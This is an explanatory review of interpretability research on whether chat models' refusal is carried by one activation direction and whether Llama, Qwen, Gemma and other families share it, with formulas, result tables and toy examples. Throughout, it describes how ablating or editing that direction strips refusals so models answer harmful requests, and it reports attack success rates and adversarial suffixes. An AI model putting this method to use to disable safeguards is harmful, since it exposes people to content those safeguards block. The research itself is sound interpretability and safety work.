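# Whether refusal in language models is one direction or many, and whether model families share it

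## What a refusal direction is and what "shared" can mean

A chat model refuses when it declines a request instead of carrying it out. Developers first train a model to predict text, then fine-tune it to follow instructions and to decline those that would help someone cause harm, such as a request for malware. The internal process that produces a refusal is less clear than the behaviour itself. Since 2024, much of the research on that process has examined one proposal, that refusal depends on a single direction in the space of the model's internal activations.

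In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) proposed that refusal is one direction. In each of 13 open chat models, they found a direction that stopped the model refusing harmful requests when removed and made it refuse harmless ones when added. Later researchers found many such directions within one model, different directions for different kinds of refusal, and differences between model families. A model family here means the models from one developer that share a design and a training lineage, such as Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen or Google's Gemma. Whether the later findings contradict the earlier one depends on what "refusal is one direction" means. The phrase can mean at least four things, and "shared between families" is just as ambiguous.

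### Activations, layers and chat templates

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In a transformer, the design behind most chat models, the vector then passes through a stack of layers (between 18 and 80 of them in the models that Arditi and colleagues studied). Each layer adds something to the vector and passes on the sum. The residual stream is this running total, one vector per token. If xᵢ is the residual stream of token i when it enters a layer, the layer makes two additions:

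x̃ᵢ = xᵢ + Attn(x₁, …, xᵢ)

xᵢ(next layer) = x̃ᵢ + MLP(x̃ᵢ)

The attention part, Attn, brings in information from the tokens up to and including this one. The MLP, a small network, works on each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities for the next token. Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so what an early layer writes stays available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it. That makes the residual stream a natural place to look for what determines whether the model answers or refuses.

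Software wraps a user's request in a chat template, in which one marker opens the user's turn, another closes it, and further tokens open the assistant's turn. The post-instruction tokens are the template tokens between the end of the request and the start of the reply. They are the same for every request, but attention carries information about the request into their vectors, and the model predicts the first word of its reply from the last of them. Most measurements in this field are therefore taken at these tokens or at the last token of the request. Templates differ between model families, so "the same position" in two families is only an approximate match. For example, Llama 2's template ends in a short closing marker, while Qwen's has a closing marker, a line break, an opening marker and the word "assistant".

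### Why a concept might be a direction

A direction in activation space is a vector of length one, and the component of an activation along it is a single number. Well before anyone studied refusal, researchers had reasons to expect that such a number could track a concept. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues found that in the word vectors of a small neural network, "king" minus "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman", as though one fixed step led from male to female. The linear representation hypothesis generalises this observation. In the version given by *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026), an activation h that encodes concepts C₁ to Cₙ is the sum of one vector for each, h = c₁ + … + cₙ. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly describes an activation as a point that lies at varying distances along thousands of directions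 at once.

There is evidence for this, but it is patchy. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a small GPT model trained on records of the board game Othello. A linear probe (a classifier that reads one weighted sum of the activation) could tell black pieces from white with only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy, but it could tell the current player's pieces from the opponent's with 99 per cent accuracy. The information was linear, but under a description that nobody had tried at first. Other concepts are not single directions under any description found so far. For example, language models place the days of the week around a circle, which takes two dimensions. Regularities that hold on one set of words can also fail on another. One well-known set of word vectors solved 75 per cent of one collection of analogies but under 30 per cent of a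 larger one.

Lee and colleagues conclude from cases like these that "concepts are linear" is too vague to test, and that a testable claim must specify the model, the place in the model, the feature and the data. They also distinguish two claims that writers often confuse: that a linear rule can read a feature off an activation, and that the model itself uses what the rule reads to produce its output. A probe can support only the first claim, so researchers studying refusal intervene on activations to test the second.

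### Difference-in-means, addition and ablation

The usual estimate of a refusal direction is a difference-in-means. The experimenter runs a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones through the model, averages the activations of each set at one layer and one token position, and subtracts:

r = μ(harmful) − μ(harmless)

The vector r has a length, which is the distance between the two averages, and a direction, r̂ = r/‖r‖. Both depend on the two sets of prompts. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed one such vector for each of eleven kinds of refusal and found typical cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 between them, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle. The prompts in the two sets also differ both in whether they are harmful and in whether the model refuses them. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that their "refusal direction" might represent something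 like harm or danger, and they use the name only to describe what the direction does.

What it does, they measured with two interventions. Activation addition adds the vector to the activations at one layer:

x′ = x + r

Directional ablation removes the component along the direction, at every layer and every token:

x′ = x − r̂r̂ᵀx

Here r̂ᵀx is how far x extends along r̂, and multiplying it by r̂ gives a vector that can be subtracted from x. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, point out that the two formulas use the estimate differently, since addition depends on the length of r and ablation ignores it. Success with both is therefore evidence about two related objects, a vector of a certain length and the line it lies along. The joint conclusion that "the" refusal direction has been found is slightly stronger than either experiment alone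 supports.

In a two-dimensional example, suppose the harmful requests average (3,1) and the harmless ones average (1,1). Then r = (2,0) and r̂ = (1,0). Adding r to the harmless mean gives the harmful mean, (3,1). Ablating r̂ subtracts (3,0) from the harmful mean and (1,0) from the harmless mean, which moves both to (0,1). Ablation therefore removes the difference between the two means by moving both to a new point, rather than by moving the harmful mean to the harmless one.

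Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function*, built their paper on this gap. Ablation treats zero as the value an activation has when the concept is absent, and nothing in a model's training makes zero mean that. Their correction adds back the harmless mean's own component:

x′ = x − r̂r̂ᵀx + r̂r̂ᵀμ(harmless)

In the example this gives (0,1) + (1,0) = (1,1), the harmless mean. In many transformers the correction matters little, but in one recurrent network plain ablation produced gibberish and the corrected version produced readable text. A comparison between families has to allow for this, because ablation can fail in a model that has a refusal direction only because zero is far from the values that model normally produces.

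### How researchers score refusal

How much we can learn from an intervention depends on how we score its effect. The score that takes the least compute uses only the model's probabilities for the first token of the reply, without generating the reply itself. Each model opens its refusals in a few stock ways, so the experimenter lists the tokens that begin them, R, and adds up their probabilities, P(refusal) = Σ pₜ over t in R. For Gemma, Arditi and colleagues listed only "I", which can also begin a helpful answer. They used this score to filter prompts and compare candidate directions, but judged the final results on whole replies.

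Some studies rely more on how a response opens. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that intervening along a refusal direction made two small models, one Qwen and one Gemma, open with refusal wording every time. Its causal claim is therefore about the opening, not about whether the model goes on refusing.

The next score comes from searching the full reply for refusal phrases. Arditi and colleagues used twelve, including "I'm sorry", "As an AI" and "I cannot", and counted a reply as a refusal if it contained any of them. They printed cases where this goes wrong. One altered model, asked to prove that the Earth is flat, politely explained that it is round. The reply contained none of the phrases, so it did not count as a refusal, though it was not harmful either. Another began by saying that as an AI it could not help with a break-in, then outlined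 one, and the phrase list counts that as a refusal. An English list would also miss a refusal in Chinese, and *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal* found a Chinese word for "as" in the vocabulary it recovered from Qwen's refusal direction.

Judge models, which are language models that read a reply and classify it, address some of this, but they do not all measure the same thing. Arditi and colleagues used Llama Guard 2, a classifier from Meta, to judge whether a reply was safe. Marshall and colleagues used Llama 3 70B to judge whether the request had been refused. Many later papers report attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests that a model answers under an intervention, as scored by a judge. A safety judge cannot distinguish a refusal from gibberish or from a reply that is harmless because the model is incompetent. For example, one altered Gemma model gave bomb-making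 instructions that would produce only a fizzy mixture of baking soda and citric acid, and Llama Guard classified them as safe. A low ASR may therefore mean that the model still refuses, or that the intervention has broken it.

Numbers from different scores therefore can't be compared directly. Even a single paper may use different measures for the two halves of the claim. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) used a judge to measure how often ablation got harmful requests answered, and refusal phrases to measure how often addition got harmless ones refused. Small gaps between two models could also be due to chance, because with 100 test prompts, a common number, a rate of 50 per cent has a standard error of 5 points.

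### Four readings of "one direction"

When someone says that refusal is one direction, the claim may be any of these:

- Sufficiency: adding one direction is enough to cause refusal.
- Necessity: removing one direction stops refusal.
- Uniqueness: no other direction does either.
- One-dimensional computation: the model decides whether to refuse from a single number, the activation's component along one line.

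Arditi and colleagues explicitly claim the first two and rightly call their work an existence proof. Their title and the phrase "one-dimensional subspace" encourage readers to infer the other two.

A direction can be sufficient for refusal without being necessary, or necessary without being sufficient. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains this distinction for a related method, which copies activations from one prompt's run into another's. If either of two components can produce a behaviour, supplying one restores it, but removing one changes nothing because the other remains. If the behaviour needs both, removing one stops it, but supplying only one does not restore it. When researchers disable certain attention heads in real models, other heads take over part of their function, about 70 per cent of it in one study. So a direction that causes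 refusal when added but has no effect when ablated might still be part of the normal mechanism.

A direction can be both sufficient and necessary for refusal without being the only one that is. Suppose activations have two coordinates, a and b, and a model refuses whenever a + b exceeds 2.5. Harmful requests lie at (2,2) and harmless ones at (0,0), so r = (2,2). Adding r to a harmless activation makes the model refuse, and ablating r̂ from a harmful one gives (0,0), which the model answers. The direction along the first coordinate passes both tests too. Ablating it from a harmful activation leaves (0,2), whose sum is 2, so the model answers. Adding a vector of the same length as r along it moves (0,0) to about (2.83, 0), so the model refuses. The same is true of the second coordinate and every direction between the two axes.

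This toy model has infinitely many refusal directions, including two at right angles, but it computes refusal from one number, the sum. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of refusal directions in real models, and they warn that directions at right angles may not be independent under intervention. The toy model is an example of this. It also shows that finding a cone isn't enough to determine how many quantities a model uses to compute refusal.

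One-dimensional computation fails in a different way. Suppose a second model refuses only when a and b both exceed 1, where a rises with dangerous content and b rises when the text is a request to act on rather than a passage to translate. Harmful requests lie at (2,2) and harmless ones at (0,2), since both are requests. Difference-in-means gives r = (2,0). Both interventions succeed, since adding r moves (0,2) to (2,2) and ablating it moves (2,2) to (0,2). But the decision also depends on b, which the experimenter missed because both sets of prompts held it constant. Adding r to a passage for translation, at (0,0), would have revealed this, because the model does not refuse at (2,0). Heimersheim and Nanda give the general rule that an experiment built on a contrast can find only the parts of a model that deal with what the contrast varies.

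Another concern is that a direction may work without being one the model itself uses. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes how copying activations along a direction can produce the intended output for the wrong reason. The direction may combine two unrelated ones, the first of which differs between the prompts but has no downstream effect, while the second has a downstream effect but does not normally carry the concept. The combined direction tracks the concept and changes the output, even though the model does not use it in its own computation.

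Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) also argue, in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, that a vector's success at steering a model does not show that it is the only vector that would work. For small interventions, the change in the model's output is approximately Jv, where v is the added vector and J is the matrix of the output's sensitivities to the activation. If some v₀ satisfies Jv₀ = 0, then v + v₀ has the same effect as v, so behaviour alone cannot single out v. In a Llama and a Qwen model, they added random components at right angles to vectors for formality, politeness and three other traits, and the outputs barely changed. They did not test refusal, and adding an inert component to a working vector hardly produces a second refusal direction. In another test, vectors from two different extraction methods, with cosines between −0.54 and 0.32, gave similar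 trait scores. The scores would also be similar if neither vector changed them much, so this result supports their claim only to the extent that each vector demonstrably steers the model, though the derivation does not depend on it.

Evidence that a refusal direction is unique would have to come from a search that could have found other directions but didn't. The test for one-dimensional computation is stricter. Refusal should stay the same when everything except the component along r̂ varies, and it should change with that component when everything else is held fixed. The prompts used must be varied enough to reveal a hidden b.

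### Three grades of sharing between models

Two models may share a method, a geometry or a mechanism, and each asks for more evidence than the one before.

Two models share a method if the same procedure works on both. The experimenter computes a difference-in-means direction in each, intervenes on it, and sees refusal fall or rise. Showing this requires only that the procedure, prompts, and score stay the same and that results are reported for every model tried, including failures. A shared method implies little else, because the procedure fits a new direction to each model. The two toy models above share a method, although one adds its inputs and the other requires both of them. Agreement between two Llamas is weaker evidence than agreement between a Llama and a Qwen, since models in one family share much of their design and training.

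Two models share geometry if their representations match under some map from one to the other. The residual streams of two models often differ in width, and then, as Yao and colleagues observe, there is no common space in which to compare vectors. Even when the widths are equal, the third coordinate of one model has no particular relation to the third coordinate of the other, so a cosine between Llama's refusal direction and Qwen's is meaningless without a map. The more freedom the map has, the weaker a match is as evidence of shared geometry. If the activations have at least as many coordinates as there are prompts, an unrestricted linear map can generally fit one model's activations to the other's exactly, whatever the models are doing. This is usually the case, since residual streams commonly have thousands of coordinates and refusal datasets often have hundreds of prompts. A convincing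 test fits the map on one set of prompts, checks it on another, and shows that the mapped refusal direction matches its counterpart better than mapped control directions match theirs.

Theory gives limited support for this kind of sharing. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey, reports a theorem that, under certain conditions, linear properties hold in either all or none of the models with equivalent output distributions. Llama and Qwen have different output distributions, so the theorem does not cover them.

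Two models share a refusal mechanism if the same internal computation produces refusal in both. Matching representations are not enough, because two models might encode harmfulness along corresponding directions but use it differently. One might refuse on that signal alone, while the other combines it with a second signal. Similarly, a probe can read information from a single model that the model does not use. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists what counts as strong evidence for a circuit, a set of components that jointly carry out some function: copying the relevant activations into another run restores the behaviour, ablating them destroys it, a simpler replacement preserves it, and the effects hold on examples not used to find the circuit. To show a shared mechanism, researchers would need that evidence for each model, and would then have to show that corresponding parts take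 in the same kind of information, combine it in the same way and act at a comparable stage. They would also need more than one model per family, because the geometry of a single trained network may be specific to that training run.

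## One direction removed or added in thirteen chat models

Arditi and colleagues tested thirteen open chat models from five series: Qwen at four sizes from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, Yi (from 01.AI) at 6 and 34 billion, Gemma at 2 and 7 billion, Llama 2 at 7, 13 and 70 billion, and Llama 3 at 8 and 70 billion. The models come from four developers, since Meta makes both Llama series. The Gemma and Llama models learned to refuse through preference optimisation, in which a model learns from comparisons between better and worse replies, while the Qwen and Yi models learned through fine-tuning on example replies.

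### Choosing a direction for each model

For each model, the experimenters averaged activations separately over 128 harmful requests and 128 harmless ones. The harmful requests came from public collections for testing safeguards, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. They then computed the difference between the two averages, called the difference-in-means, at every layer and every post-instruction token. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers and five such tokens, which gives 160 candidate vectors.

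A further 32 prompts of each kind decided between the candidates. The score was the log-odds of refusal at the first token of the reply:

s = log( P(refusal) / (1 − P(refusal)) )

The score s is zero when the model is as likely to begin with a refusal as with anything else. The experimenters ablated each candidate direction and averaged s over the harmful prompts, then added it and averaged s over the harmless ones. They chose the candidate whose ablation lowered the score most, provided that adding it brought the score on harmless prompts above zero and ablating it left the model's next-token probabilities on harmless prompts almost unchanged. They also excluded the last fifth of the layers, where a direction might represent only the word "I". Removing such a direction would stop the model from writing its usual refusal without affecting what leads it to refuse.

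After they removed the direction from Llama 3 8B, the model could still repeat its standard refusal sentence when asked, so the intervention had not just blocked the words.

The table gives the depth of the chosen layer as a share of all layers, the two scores, and the change in accuracy on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite false answers.

| Model | Layer depth | Score after removal (harmful prompts) | Score after addition (harmless prompts) | Change on TruthfulQA (points) |
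|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.8B | 63% | −4.4 | 1.6 | −4.6 |
| Qwen 7B | 53% | −5.4 | 1.1 | −3.7 |
| Qwen 14B | 58% | −5.1 | 1.6 | −2.5 |
| Qwen 72B | 78% | −4.2 | 1.9 | −1.4 |
| Yi 6B | 63% | −6.7 | 2.0 | −5.9 |
| Yi 34B | 62% | −11.1 | 1.9 | −3.5 |
| Gemma 2B | 56% | −14.4 | 6.7 | −5.4 |
| Gemma 7B | 50% | −12.2 | 6.9 | −2.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | 44% | −5.3 | 5.9 | −3.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | 65% | −4.4 | 2.8 | −1.4 |
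| Llama 2 70B | 26% | −4.6 | 5.2 | −1.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 38% | −9.7 | 7.7 | −3.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 31% | −7.8 | 0.1 | −2.3 |

The depths vary widely even within one series, with the three Llama 2 models at 44, 65 and 26 per cent. Nine of the directions come from the last token of the prompt, while both Llama 3 directions come from the marker that closes the user's turn, four tokens earlier. Because the rule selects only one candidate, a small difference between two good ones can move the choice by many layers, so the depths are weak evidence about where each model computes refusal.

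The differences between the addition scores matter more for the claim. In terms of probability, Gemma 7B's score of 6.9 means it refuses about 99.9 per cent of the time, Qwen 7B's 1.1 means about 75 per cent, and Llama 3 70B's unrounded score of 0.13 means about 53 per cent. Removing Llama 3 70B's direction works well, but adding it only just meets the condition for sufficiency. The Qwen and Yi scores all lie between 1.1 and 2.0, and the Gemma and Llama scores, apart from Llama 3 70B's, lie between 2.8 and 7.7. This split coincides with both the difference in training method and a difference in developers, and the lists of refusal openings used to calculate the scores vary between model series, so the cause is unclear.

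### What removal and addition did

The main test used 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench and 100 new, harmless requests from Alpaca. JailbreakBench covers ten categories, such as malware, fraud and privacy. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all the harmful requests and hardly any harmless ones. Ablating the chosen direction reduced refusals of harmful requests, and adding it led the models to refuse harmless ones.

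Arditi and colleagues show most of these results in charts, but also give numbers for Llama 3 8B. Ablation reduced the share of replies containing a refusal phrase from 95 to 1 per cent, and the share that Llama Guard 2 judged safe from 97 to 15 per cent. At least 14 of the 100 replies therefore contained neither a refusal phrase nor anything the judge considered harmful, so full compliance was less common than the refusal rate alone would suggest.

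Subtracting the vector at one layer, x′ = x − r, had nearly the same effect on refusal in Llama 3 8B as ablation (1 per cent refusals, 16 per cent safe), but it disturbed the models more in other ways. On each model's own replies to harmless requests, ablation raised the loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) by between 0.003 and 0.068, and subtraction raised it by between 0.10 and 0.60. The experimenters' plot of Gemma 7B's activations suggests that this is because subtraction moves harmless activations farther from the harmful ones by the full length of r, into a region where the model's activations rarely fall, whereas ablation moves them much less.

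With the direction added, Gemma 7B declined to list the benefits of yoga because the poses might strain the body, and declined to list some English verbs on the ground that doing so would be illegal and unethical. Adding the vector seems to produce a judgment that the request is harmful, or at least the reasons that usually accompany one. Testing whether harmfulness has its own direction, separate from the refusal direction, requires harmful prompts that the model answers or harmless prompts that it refuses.

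In another example, the experimenters asked Llama 3 8B which of five requests it should reject. With its refusal direction, r̂, removed, the model picked the same three as before, although the reasons it gave no longer made sense. This is one conversation, but it suggests that some of the model's information about which requests to refuse does not depend on r̂.

### Effects on other abilities

The benchmark results come from models whose weights were changed so that no component can write along r̂, which is mathematically equivalent to ablating it. On five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and arithmetic, accuracy fell by less than one point on average. The main exceptions were Qwen 7B, which lost 2.0 points on MMLU (a broad test of knowledge) and 6.3 on GSM8K (school arithmetic), and Yi 34B, which lost a little over one point on each of two tests.

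Accuracy on TruthfulQA, however, fell in all thirteen models, by 3.2 points on average. Arditi and colleagues point out that the benchmark includes questions about misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies, which are close to what these models refuse. When asked why governments lie about UFOs being alien ships, the ordinary Llama 3 8B rejected the premise, while the altered model called the question an "eternal question" and offered reasons why a government might hide the truth.

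On this reading, contradicting a user's false premise is similar to refusing, but milder, and both use the same direction. Alternatively, r̂ may also carry information unrelated to refusal that helps the model answer truthfully. The benchmark can't distinguish the two explanations. But in all five series the loss shrinks as the models get larger, for example from 4.6 points in the smallest Qwen to 1.4 in the largest. So under either explanation, larger models depend less on this direction to answer truthfully.

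### The system prompt and a difference between families

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a developer puts before the user's request. The templates that Arditi and colleagues list for extracting the directions have no system prompt. For one comparison, however, they followed HarmBench, a standard test of safeguards, which requires each model's default system prompt. They tested the Llama 2 and Qwen models that HarmBench covers, using its 159 standard harmful requests and its judge model, and then repeated the test without the system prompt. The figures are ASRs in per cent.

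| Model | No intervention | Direction removed, default system prompt | Direction removed, no system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0 | 22.6 | 79.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.5 | 6.9 | 61.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.0 | 4.4 | 62.9 |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0 | 79.2 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5 | 84.3 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5 | 78.0 | 79.2 |

With 159 prompts, a rate near 80 per cent has a standard error of about 3 points, so the small gap for Qwen 7B could be due to chance. The gaps for Llama 2, between 54 and 59 points, are too large to be due to chance.

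Llama 2's default system prompt contains lengthy instructions to avoid harmful, unethical or illegal content, while Qwen's only describes the model as a helpful assistant. The experimenters first suspected that this difference explained the gap, so they gave the Qwen models Llama 2's prompt. The ASR fell only from 79.2 to 75.5 per cent for Qwen 7B and from 84.3 to 78.0 per cent for Qwen 14B. They then tried twelve system prompts on both 7B models. Llama 2's ASR averaged 30.0 per cent with a standard deviation of 23.3, and Qwen's averaged 76.7 per cent with a standard deviation of 5.9. They tentatively concluded that Llama 2 models respond more to system-level instructions in general, but said that a more systematic study would have to confirm this.

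This result limits the claim that the direction is necessary. For Llama 2, removing the direction stops refusal only under the conditions in which the experimenters found it. Ablation removed r̂ at every layer and every token, so if the failed attempts were refusals rather than useless replies, Llama 2 must have produced them without r̂. It might have a second route to refusal that the system prompt activates, or the prompt might shift refusal onto a somewhat different direction. Extracting a new direction with the system prompt in place would help to distinguish these explanations, because ablating that direction should stop refusal if the second is right. The difference may also be specific to Llama 2 rather than common to Llama models, since this comparison did not include Llama 3.

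### What a direction chosen model by model can show

The selection rule favors candidate directions that remove refusal when ablated and cause it when added, the same two properties the paper then claims for the chosen direction. This isn't circular, because the final tests used different prompts and there was no guarantee that any candidate would meet the conditions. One did in each of thirteen models from four developers, which is good evidence of a shared method.

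It provides very little evidence about whether the direction is unique. The rule keeps the best candidate and discards the rest, however well they worked, and all the candidates come from the same contrast between two sets of prompts. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* compares six ways of finding a refusal direction in Qwen3-1.7B, for refusals to answer questions that go beyond the model's training data. The directions estimated from activations (by probes or by difference-in-means) have cosines of 0.33 to 0.59 with each other, and the two derived from the model's output have a cosine of 0.64. Between these two groups, the cosines are only 0.09 to 0.27, compared with about 0.02 for random directions. These refusals concern missing knowledge rather than harm, so the numbers may not carry over, but they are a reason to doubt that difference-in-means finds the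 only refusal direction.

The thirteen-model study does not show whether model families share the geometry of refusal, because the experimenters fitted no maps between models. They compared models only within a lineage, using four chat models and their base models, the versions that exist before chat fine-tuning and do not refuse. A chat model shares coordinates with its base model, so the two can be compared directly. The base models' activations had a high cosine similarity with the chat model's refusal direction on harmful prompts and a low one on harmless prompts. Arditi and colleagues infer that fine-tuning reuses an existing representation instead of building one. If they are right, the direction must have represented something other than refusal in the base model, and the obvious guess is harm.

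They studied the mechanism in only one model, Qwen 1.8B, and with only one adversarial suffix, a string of apparent nonsense that makes a model answer a harmful request when added to the end of it. On 128 harmful requests, the suffix lowered the activations' cosine similarity with the refusal direction to about the level of harmless requests, while a random suffix of the same length left it high. The eight attention heads that contribute most to the direction normally attend to the request, but with the adversarial suffix they attended to the suffix instead. The component along the refusal direction fell when refusal did, even though nobody edited the activations, which makes it less likely that the direction works only as an artefact of the intervention. Support for a shared mechanism would require finding heads with the same role in the other twelve models.

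### Refusal as a direction plus an offset

Marshall and colleagues accept the single direction but dispute where its zero lies. In their account, the degree of refusal in an activation x is

α(x) = r·(x − μ(harmless)) / ‖r‖²

This function is affine, meaning linear plus a constant. It equals 0 at the harmless mean and 1 at the harmful mean. Ablation omits the constant, and how much that matters depends on where the two means lie.

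In the earlier example, with the harmless mean at (1,1) and the harmful mean at (3,1), ablation moves both to (0,1), where α is −0.5. This is slightly past the harmless mean, and the model's output will probably remain coherent. If the means are instead at (10,1) and (12,1), r is the same and ablation again gives (0,1), but α is now −5. Ablation has moved the harmless mean by five times the distance between the two means, so incoherent output would not be surprising.

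The offset also lets an experimenter set the degree of refusal instead of shifting it. Adding r raises α by 1 from its starting value, so the result still depends on the prompt. Marshall and colleagues' method, affine concept editing, applies the corrected ablation described earlier and then adds a chosen multiple of r. If refusal depended only on the component along r̂, a model would refuse harmful and harmless prompts equally often when they were given the same α.

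They tried this on ten open models, including some from the Llama, Qwen, Yi and Gemma families, editing one layer near the middle of each. In Llama 3 8B, the refusal rates for harmful and harmless prompts came much closer together than with addition alone, but they did not coincide at 0 and 1. The method worked best slightly outside that range, at about −0.5 and 1.5. Other models also became more predictable, though no method gave full control over some of them. This is close to a direct test of one-dimensional computation, and the models don't quite pass it. The rest of the activation still affects refusal, unless the estimate of r is slightly wrong.

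One of the ten models, Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, is a recurrent network rather than a transformer. It carries information forward in a state that it updates token by token, and it has no attention over earlier tokens. In this model, ablation produced gibberish, while affine editing produced readable text. Marshall and colleagues inspected the activations and found that ablation was a far stronger intervention here than in Llama 2. A single direction therefore affects refusal in at least one network without attention. However, they demonstrate fluent text with only one printed reply, and their results do not show that the model computes refusal as a transformer does.

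In *COSMIC*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) compared ablation with affine editing on newer transformers and found that neither was better on every model. In Qwen2.5-72B, ablation gave an attack success rate of about 89 per cent and affine editing about 57. In Gemma 2 9B, ablation gave about 46 per cent and affine editing about 78. They suggest that different models may represent refusal in structurally different ways. But they applied ablation at every layer and the affine edit at only one, so the comparison varies both the method and the number of layers. Qwen's result could just mean that editing one layer is not enough. Gemma's result is better evidence that the offset matters, because the affine edit was more effective even though it was applied at only one layer.

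They also tried to restore refusal in five models with weakened safeguards by adding one, two or three times the vector. Refusal did not rise steadily with the multiple in any of them, and with the two larger multiples, Gemma 2 9B answered harmful requests more often than it had without the vector. This fits neither account, because if refusal increased along a line, with or without an offset, adding more of the vector should have increased refusal, at least until the output broke down.

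### Later checks of the method

Siu and colleagues also repeated the original selection procedure on eight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The procedure found no usable direction in Gemma 2 27B, where the average activations for harmful and harmless requests are unusually similar. Their own results for affine editing in that model are unclear, because they report an attack success rate of 53 per cent in a table but say in their discussion of limitations that they could not ablate refusal.

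They criticise the procedure for recognising refusals by their opening tokens. COSMIC, their alternative, ignores the output. It picks the candidate that maximises

cos(ā₊, b̄) + cos(ā, b̄₋)

where ā and b̄ are the mean activations for harmless and harmful prompts, ā₊ is the harmless mean after addition, and b̄₋ is the harmful mean after ablation. In other words, it looks for the vector that best turns each kind of activation into the other. It did about as well as the original procedure, which makes it unlikely that the original results depend on the list of refusal tokens.

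The same group then used a system prompt to make the models refuse everything, and estimated the direction again. Since the models now refused both harmful and harmless prompts, the difference-in-means could reflect harm but hardly refusal. In Llama 3.1 8B, ablating this direction gave an ASR of 84 per cent, compared with 63 per cent for the direction estimated from ordinary prompts. In Qwen2.5-72B, the ASR was 17 per cent, compared with 89 per cent. So a contrast in harm alone is enough to find a working direction in the Llama model but not in the large Qwen model. Results from one system prompt are weak evidence for a claim about model families, but the same steps clearly do not always isolate the same thing.

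Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, applied the method to Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, but used a different contrast, between prompts the model refused and prompts it did not. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the direction lowered refusal of harmful requests and adding it raised refusal of harmless ones, as in the older models. They then gave Llama the same questions about dangerous biology, chemistry and computing in open and multiple-choice form. It often refused the open questions, but almost never refused when told to choose one of four answers by letter. For the questions it refused most often, the cosine between the activations and the refusal direction was about 0.11 to 0.12 in the open form and under 0.04 in the multiple-choice form, close to the level of harmless prompts. Because the topic was the same in both forms, the direction in this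 model appears to track whether the model is about to refuse more closely than it tracks how dangerous the subject is.

In Qwen3-8B the cosines were near zero for both forms, and Epifantsev and colleagues call that evidence only suggestive. They show the removal and addition checks only for Llama. Qwen3 refused about 1 per cent of the open questions, which left only 67 refused questions to analyse, while Llama refused about 10 per cent. The weak signal may be due to how seldom Qwen3 refuses this material rather than to a difference in how it represents refusal.

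Newer models may also keep more of their refusals after direction-based removal. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) compares new models with their predecessors and reports that refusal persisted much more in the newer OLMo model, somewhat more in the newer Qwen and Gemma models, and no more in Mistral Small. Only the OLMo difference was statistically clear. Single-direction ablation has also failed outright on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B.

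The most direct challenge to the original measurement is over where to estimate the direction. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) studied transformers, recurrent networks and state-space models, the last two of which replace attention with a running state, and a hybrid of attention and state-space layers. They estimated one direction from the residual stream and another from a layer's output before it is added to the stream. Adding the layer-output direction to the activations during a reply made the models refuse jailbreak prompts. In Falcon-Mamba, a state-space model, it cut the success of one type of jailbreak from 98 to 5 per cent. Adding the residual-stream direction instead produced degenerate output, including in the transformers Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. When the direction and the size of the push were held fixed, applying it to the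 layer's output rather than the residual stream made no clear difference.

That conflicts with the evidence on transformers. Arditi and colleagues estimated all thirteen of their directions in the residual stream, and Siu and colleagues and Epifantsev and colleagues both controlled refusal in Llama 3.1 8B with directions estimated there. Bosco and Srinivasan's failure may be specific to their setup, because they added a vector throughout the reply to defend against jailbreaks and did not choose their residual-stream direction by the original selection rule. Their case is stronger outside transformers. In the recurrent network RWKV-6, a push along the direction in the residual stream did nothing, while a push of the same relative size at the point where the layer writes its output reduced jailbreak success. Together with the gibberish from RWKV v5, this suggests that the original procedure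 does not carry over unchanged to recurrent networks. One study attributes the problem to the zero point and the other to the place of measurement, but neither tested the other's explanation.

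## Searches that find many directions

The original procedure kept only one direction per model, so it could not show whether there are others. Wollschläger and colleagues looked for others without averaging any activations. They started from a random direction and improved it by gradient descent, which changes a vector in small steps to reduce a numerical error. The error measured how poorly the direction did what a refusal direction should do. This search can find directions that no contrast between two sets of prompts would produce, so it can test whether a model has only one refusal direction.

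### What the search looks for

Wollschläger and colleagues set two conditions for a refusal direction. First, adding larger multiples of it should make the model steadily more likely to refuse. Second, ablating it should make the model answer harmful requests that it used to refuse, without changing its replies to harmless requests. The directions that Siu and colleagues added to five models did not meet the first condition.

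The error has three parts. The first is high if the model is unlikely to give a prescribed answer to a harmful request when the direction is ablated. The second is high if the model is unlikely to give a prescribed refusal to a harmless request when the direction is added. The third measures how much ablation changes the model's next-token probabilities on harmless requests. The search adds the direction at only one strength, so the error does not require refusal to rise steadily as the strength increases. The experimenters later tested whether it does in Gemma 2 2B by varying the strength.

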